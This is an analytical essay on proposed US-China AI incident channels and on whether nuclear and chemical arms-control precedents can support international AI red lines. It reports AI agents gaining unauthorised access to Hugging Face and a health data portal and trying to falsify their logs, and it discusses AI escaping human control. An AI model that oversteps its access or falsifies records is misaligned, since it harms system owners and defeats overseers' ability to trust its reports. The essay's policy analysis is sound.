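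Neither government appears to have published a definition of an incident. The American fact sheet doesn't contain one, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was also unclear what the two sides would have to tell each other. On 3 October Washington was still planning to propose the notification system, according to the headline of Brown (2026), *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*. Two days before the Shenzhen summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The summit didn't visibly settle this. Trump said afterwards that some minimal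 safeguards would be a good thing, but when a reporter asked what that meant, he said that he and Xi had not discussed definitions (iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*).

The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) contrasts this with the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, when both knew what a nuclear incident looked like. The contrast is slightly overstated, because they did not agree until 1971 to notify each other immediately of an accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. Two governments can therefore set up a channel before they agree on rules for using it, though they have to write the rules eventually.

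Analysts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested different triggers for notification. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Under that trigger, Washington would have had to notify Beijing in July, when OpenAI's agents did this to Hugging Face. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital, and the Hugging Face attack might not have qualified. An OpenAI agent's breach of a government health data portal in Australia would probably fall outside both descriptions, because it was in neither country and caused no known harm on that scale.

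The World Health Organization's rules on disease outbreaks suggest how to define events that nobody can list in advance. A government has to ask whether an outbreak is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it is likely to spread abroad, and whether it is likely to lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify the organisation within 24 hours. An AI version could ask whether a system acted without authorisation, whether it reached computers outside the developer's control, whether it could affect the other country, and whether the developer has failed to contain it. Officials could answer these questions without agreeing on what superintelligence is.

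An alert would also have to be believable. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks how either government could assure the other that agents inside its infrastructure were not a deliberate attack. A government that had launched a deliberate attack could still report it as an accident. Logs might help show which it was, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to falsify theirs. Sharing genuine logs could also reveal how a company's models and defences work. Triolo thinks the channel's durability depends on how the two sides protect such information.

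A government can pass on only what its companies have noticed and reported. Triolo points out that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring developers to report serious incidents. Even then, the warning may come late. The July attack took place between the 11th and the 13th, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th, but OpenAI didn't discover until the 20th that its own agents were probably responsible.

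## Whether the comparison with nuclear and chemical weapons holds

Arguments for AI red lines often start with the Cold War. In July 1968, while Soviet weapons were reaching North Vietnam for use against American troops, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which is meant to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons. In 1972 they signed the Biological Weapons Convention and, in the first SALT agreements, limited some of their own nuclear missiles. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, argues that SALT shows even bitter rivals can cooperate when their existence is at stake. *Guardrails for the machine age*, a September 2026 editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, urged Trump and Xi to show similar statesmanship and agree on red lines for self-improving models.

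At its strongest, this argument doesn't require AI to resemble a bomb. Washington and Moscow traded little, armed each other's enemies and still found limits that served both, so distrust alone can't make an agreement on AI impossible. To conclude that an agreement is likely to work, however, its supporters need further premises:

- Each side fears the shared danger more than it wants to win the race.
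- Each can give up the forbidden thing and keep most of what it values.
- Each can detect serious cheating in time, or would lose little by missing it.
- Governments control the thing they promise to limit.
- The earlier treaties restrained the rivals who signed them.

Some Cold War treaties support these premises better than others. The NPT mainly restricted other countries, since both superpowers kept their nuclear weapons. The United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention, and the Soviet Union violated the convention from the start. SALT is the best precedent because both sides limited weapons they valued, but each could verify the other's compliance by counting missile silos from space.

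### When a weapon looks like a civilian product

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains why some technologies are harder to control than others. Nearly all military technology has civilian uses, so the paper examines how easily an outsider can tell the military version from the civilian one. This depends on what the technology looks like, how people make and deploy it, and how quickly they could convert it from one use to the other. If the two versions look alike, inspectors need closer access to catch a violation.

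Vaynman and Volpe also ask how widely armies and industry use the technology. Governments are less willing to admit inspectors to a drone factory, where they might learn about many other weapons and commercial products, than to a uranium plant, where they learn little about the country's tanks or aircraft. The table gives some of Vaynman and Volpe's classifications.

| Technology | Easy to tell military from civilian? | Use | Result |
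|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range rockets, 1944–1970 | No | Narrow | Talks failed over inspections |
| Long-range rockets, since 1970 | Yes | Narrow | Several treaties |
| Warships and merchant ships | Yes | Wide | Treaties checked by each side's own intelligence |
| Nuclear | No | Narrow | Treaty with intrusive inspections |
| Chemical | No | Narrow in armies, wide in industry | Treaty with intrusive inspections |
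| Biological, since 1953 | No | Narrow in armies, wide in industry | Treaty without inspectors |
| Spacecraft, since 1970 | No | Wide | Talks on anti-satellite weapons failed |
| Cyber weapons | No | Wide | No agreement |

Missile limits became easier to negotiate once missiles could be told apart from space rockets. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but the Soviet Union launched its spacecraft and missiles with the same boosters from the same sites. The United States therefore wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s missiles sat in underground silos, while space rockets had become larger and flew from well-known launch centres. American negotiators stopped demanding inspections, and the SALT agreements followed.

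Spacecraft developed in the opposite direction. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and in the late 1970s Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to count the American Space Shuttle as an anti-satellite weapon. Inspections might have settled such disputes, but the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that the information they disclosed could create "an unacceptable risk". By then armies and businesses both relied on satellites, so inspections would have revealed a great deal of information.

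Vaynman and Volpe describe a "dead zone" for arms control, where a technology is widespread and looks the same in military and civilian use. They expect AI to fall into it. An outsider can't tell what an AI system is for without access to its inner workings, and that access could expose other weapons and products that use similar software.

This is a serious objection to treaties on military AI, but the evidence for it is weaker than the confident prediction suggests. Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 technologies over 29 periods and judged that 23 of the periods strongly supported their theory. Only five periods fall in the dead zone, and for one of those, motor vehicles, they record no attempt at an agreement. They give chemical and modern biological technology the same scores in their main table but put only the biological kind in the dead zone, so the scores alone don't explain why the chemical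 weapons treaty has inspectors and the biological weapons treaty doesn't. They also left out technologies that merely improve other weapons, which might exclude much of AI.

Their theory also concerns limits on military uses, whereas some proposed red lines would apply to everyone. If governments banned all training above a compute threshold, inspectors would not have to work out whether a training run was military. They would still need access to data centres that hold secrets, so the disclosure problem would remain, and the public would lose any civilian benefits of the forbidden models.

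For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting behaviours rather than capabilities, because outsiders can often observe the effects of an action. They concede that states could then respond only after the damage was done. Responding afterwards may be tolerable for an intrusion into a computer network, but it is poor protection against an engineered pandemic.

### AI beside the bomb and nerve gas

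Several of the properties that made nuclear and chemical weapons controllable are missing or weaker in AI.

| Property | Nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical input | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Some controlled ingredients, many common ones | Advanced chips for training, far fewer to run a finished model |
| Visible tests | Explosions that shake the ground | Small trials are easy to hide | Nothing an outsider would notice |
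| Civilian value | Electricity and medicine | A huge industry, though it has little use for nerve agents | Almost every part of the economy |
| Makers | Nine states | States and a few terrorists | A few leading companies, with many followers |
| Ease of copying | Each bomb needs new material | Each batch needs new ingredients | Anyone with the weights can copy a file |
| Military value | Very high | Low against protected troops | Wide, and possibly decisive |
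| Shared memory of catastrophe | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | The First World War | None on that scale |
| Source of the danger | People who use it, and accidents | People who use it, and accidents | Also, possibly, the system's own actions |

For anyone drafting a red line, the biggest problem with the comparison is that advanced AI has both civilian and military value. States could give up chemical weapons and keep their chemical industries because the weapons had little military value. They could put nuclear plants under inspection because the plants had few purposes. A government that limits advanced AI might give up both an economic and a military advantage. Lee (2026), in *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?*, observes that nuclear weapons rarely entered daily life, while people argue about AI both as an everyday tool and as a threat to humanity's future.

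Nuclear powers could also accept limits because once a country can survive an attack and still destroy its attacker, more warheads add little. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a history of early attempts to control nuclear technology, points out that AI has no obvious level beyond which further improvement adds little. A country with the best system might still want a better one, so matching a rival may not make either side feel safe.

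Governments built the first nuclear weapons in secret, while companies build most advanced AI and sell access to it. This difference matters less than critics often suggest, because private companies also make most of the world's chemicals. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires governments to pass laws that bind those companies. Its drafters had to design inspections that protected trade secrets, and the drafters of an AI treaty could learn from how they did it.

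A shared catastrophe does not reliably lead to arms control. Everyone saw what a nuclear weapon did to Hiroshima, but the most ambitious plan for controlling atomic energy failed the following year. The test ban and the Moscow hotline came in 1963, soon after the Cuban missile crisis, in which no city was destroyed. A near miss may therefore be enough, provided that governments agree on what nearly happened. Goldberg, introducing an interview in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, notes that sharp differences remain between governments, particularly between rich and poor countries, over what makes AI dangerous.

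The danger from an AI system itself has no nuclear equivalent, because a warhead may explode by accident but can't try to escape human control. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* argues that a superintelligent system would be an agent with its own objectives rather than a tool, so the usual assumption that a human controls the weapon would fail. If that is right, deterrence won't work as it does between governments, because a government may have nothing with which to threaten an escaped system. Experts disagree about how likely this is, and that disagreement affects whether rivals have a common interest in stopping development.

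### What advanced chips restore

Chips make AI somewhat more like nuclear technology, because they are physical and few companies can make the best ones. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw on nuclear history, finds that several researchers therefore want to govern chips much as governments control uranium and plutonium. One of them, Mauricio Baker, argues that verification for AI could become no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have handled, if governments focus on chips and prepare the methods early.

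The chips are also concentrated in a few countries. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75 percent, China's at 15 percent and the European Union's at about 5 percent. An agreement between the United States and China could cover about nine tenths of that capacity.

An AI chip is more like a centrifuge that enriches uranium than like uranium itself, because it can be reused after making the dangerous product. It also emits no radiation for inspectors to detect. The product is a set of model weights, which anyone can copy once they leak, so controlling chips can slow the training of new models but does little about models that people already have.

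### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946, when the United States had the only atomic bombs, a committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that an international body control the raw materials and run all dangerous nuclear work. Countries would no longer have to guess whether a neighbour's plant was peaceful, because no country would own a plant that did dangerous work.

Bernard Baruch presented a modified version of the Acheson-Lilienthal report's plan at the United Nations on 14 June 1946 and told delegates they had to choose "between the quick and the dead", as Williams (2005) recounts. The report had relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Baruch added penalties that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system of control was working.

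Days later, the Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order. Governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones, then work out the controls. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its own bomb project while America still had bombs, whereas Gromyko's required America to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building any. Zaidi and Dafoe write that serious negotiations had failed by the end of the year. The formal talks continued until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, according to *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, an essay on the lessons for AI.

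The plan failed partly because the United States was ahead. Even if it had destroyed every bomb, its scientists would have known how to build more, while the Soviet Union would have given up its chance to learn. Benjamin Boudreaux, whose work Hatz reviews, concludes that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure overdetermined, meaning that it had more than enough causes. Mistrust had been growing since early 1945, the two countries had conflicting interests around the world, and by mid-1946 Washington had given up whatever hope it had in the plan.

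For AI, this history counts most heavily against freezing existing stocks. By The Korea Times' figures, a freeze on AI chips would fix the American lead over China at five to one, and Beijing would have good reason to see it as a new Baruch Plan. A ban on something neither country has built, such as fully automated self-improvement, would look fairer, though the country with more chips could still break it faster.

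Waiting for a rival to catch up has its own dangers. The superpowers did not limit their main nuclear missiles until 1972, by which time they had built tens of thousands of warheads. Parity in AI might also be brief, because the value of AI does not plateau. Negotiators waiting for parity would first have to decide how to measure it, since the gap between the American and Chinese shares of chips is large, while estimates put the best Chinese models only months behind.

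### The bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970, about 25 years after Hiroshima. It recognises as nuclear powers the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. They promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and agreed to inspections. In return, they kept the right to civilian nuclear technology.

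The Non-Proliferation Treaty is an unequal bargain, and the nuclear powers have not disarmed. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea built a bomb after announcing its withdrawal. Still, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, though many others could have built them. Members without the bomb gained assurance that their neighbours would not build one either. Vaynman and Volpe report that West German officials worried that inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but also saw that inspections would reassure Moscow and so reduce its incentive to attack.

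An AI version would let a few countries develop the most capable models, under agreed limits, while the rest gave up developing them in exchange for access. Hatz describes two proposals along these lines. "Chips for Peace", by Cullen O'Keefe, would have members regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI and withhold chips from non-members. "NPT+", by Nicholas Emery-Xu and colleagues, would combine limits on the spread of advanced AI with rules on its use and a system for sharing benefits.

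Sharing AI is harder than sharing nuclear power was. A supplier can sell a country electricity, or a reactor that is hard to use for making bombs. A general-purpose model that helps a hospital may also be able to help a weapons programme, and a customer can use its answers to train another model. Suppliers could keep the weights and offer access over the internet, but customers would then depend on a foreign company and government that could cut them off. Countries that accepted this would also give up a place in a major industry, whereas most NPT members gave up a weapon they had no immediate plans to build.

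The unequal bargain fits some dangers better than others. Keeping models that can design weapons in few hands helps prevent terrorists and small states from getting them. But exempting the leading developers makes little sense if the worry is that a system will escape its makers' control, because those developers are the most likely to build such a system. A red line against loss of control would have to bind the United States and China first.

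Countries without frontier developers do have something to bargain with. In an essay summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr suggest that countries such as India, Japan and Brazil make access to their combined markets conditional on independent audits and testing before release. This would give them influence that most non-nuclear states lacked in 1968, though a company could still use a dangerous model internally without selling it.

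### An agency or a smaller start

Many people want an international agency for AI like the one that inspects nuclear plants. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) records that OpenAI's leaders proposed one in 2023 and that the UN Secretary-General backed the idea the same year. China formally proposed an AI institution in July 2025. A post on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, takes that proposal as its starting point and argues that AI has exposed the limits of national regulation, as nuclear technology once did. More than 30 political leaders now support creating an agency, according to PYMNTS.

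The nuclear agency's history should lower expectations for an AI equivalent. Governments set it up in 1957 with modest powers, after the plan for full international control had failed. It began inspecting most countries' civilian plants only after the NPT required them to accept inspections. An AI agency founded before any treaty would also have no prohibition to enforce. It could still develop tests, collect incident reports and train inspectors, which would save time if governments later agreed on a red line. *Silicon Sovereigns* adds that international organisations are often badly suited to working directly with companies. An AI agency would have to work with them, at least through national governments.

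McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, looks for lessons that don't require a new agency. He thinks a treaty could stigmatize the most dangerous kinds of AI, as the NPT stigmatized building nuclear weapons, but warns that AI is much easier to copy and that governments would struggle to choose which dangers to ban. He also suggests that one power, the European Union, could restrain itself first and persistently press the others to reciprocate. Cold War thinkers called this approach GRIT (graduated reciprocation in tension reduction). But the EU has only about 5 percent of the world's AI computing, so Washington and Beijing would feel little obligation to match its restraint.

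Fujimoto and Benz defend the nuclear comparison for military AI on the grounds that the stakes are similar, that nuclear history has the longest record of rival superpowers checking each other's compliance, and that AI researchers already know the basic ideas. They concede that it may be too early for AI arms control. Nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements that both sides accept, but no comparable measurement shows what harm an AI system might do. Researchers are trying to work out how models reach their answers, but their methods don't yet give results that all experts would accept. Fujimoto and Benz therefore want AI researchers to help develop verification tools, and they discuss information exchanges that could build confidence in the meantime. This is a better use of the comparison than copying an institution, because it identifies what AI arms control still lacks.

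Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, argue that technology executives' warnings make international legal efforts to regulate AI urgent. Koh earlier helped form the Oxford Process, a group of international lawyers who drafted statements on how existing law applies to cyber operations. More than 100 experts signed each statement, and the group planned to address AI too, according to Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI*. Such statements don't require a treaty, or depend on AI resembling nuclear weapons. They can clarify what states already owe one another, for instance when an AI agent breaks into a foreign hospital's computers, but they can't create an inspectorate or ban a model that has harmed nobody.

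### A failed likeness and a failed conclusion

Some critics think the nuclear comparison does more harm than good. McNamara cites Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House, a London think tank, who object that it distracts from more realistic dangers, such as AI failing while it runs national infrastructure. Other critics in Hatz's review stress that software is hard to monitor and changes faster than institutions do, and that governments disagree about the risks.

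These critics have good reasons to reject a copy of the nuclear system, but they have not shown that red lines for AI are impossible. If nuclear inspections work because plutonium is scarce, that reason for optimism doesn't apply to AI weights, which are not scarce, but an agreement might still work for another reason. For example, a promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches doesn't depend on scarce materials, and leaders may keep it because breaking it would endanger them. Hatz argues that research into why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful to someone designing a different one.

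Governments can also change some of the properties that make a technology hard to control. Missiles became easier to tell from space rockets when their builders started putting them in silos. Alan Hickey, whose work Hatz reviews, recommends making permitted and restricted AI systems easier to tell apart so that inspectors could check them later. Developers might do this by keeping the largest training runs and military work in separate data centres, which would also expose fewer unrelated secrets to inspectors.

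One of the differences could even make agreement easier. A nuclear bomb mainly threatens the country it is aimed at, whereas an AI system beyond human control would also threaten its builder. If a government thinks losing control would be nine times as bad as winning the race would be good, it should prefer that both sides stop once it puts the chance of losing control above 10 percent, even if it is sure to win. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, puts the chance that advanced AI ends humanity within thirty years at 10 to 20 percent, according to The Korea Times. A government that accepted his estimate would have reason to negotiate, but one that put the chance at 2 percent would have reason to keep racing, however good the inspections were.
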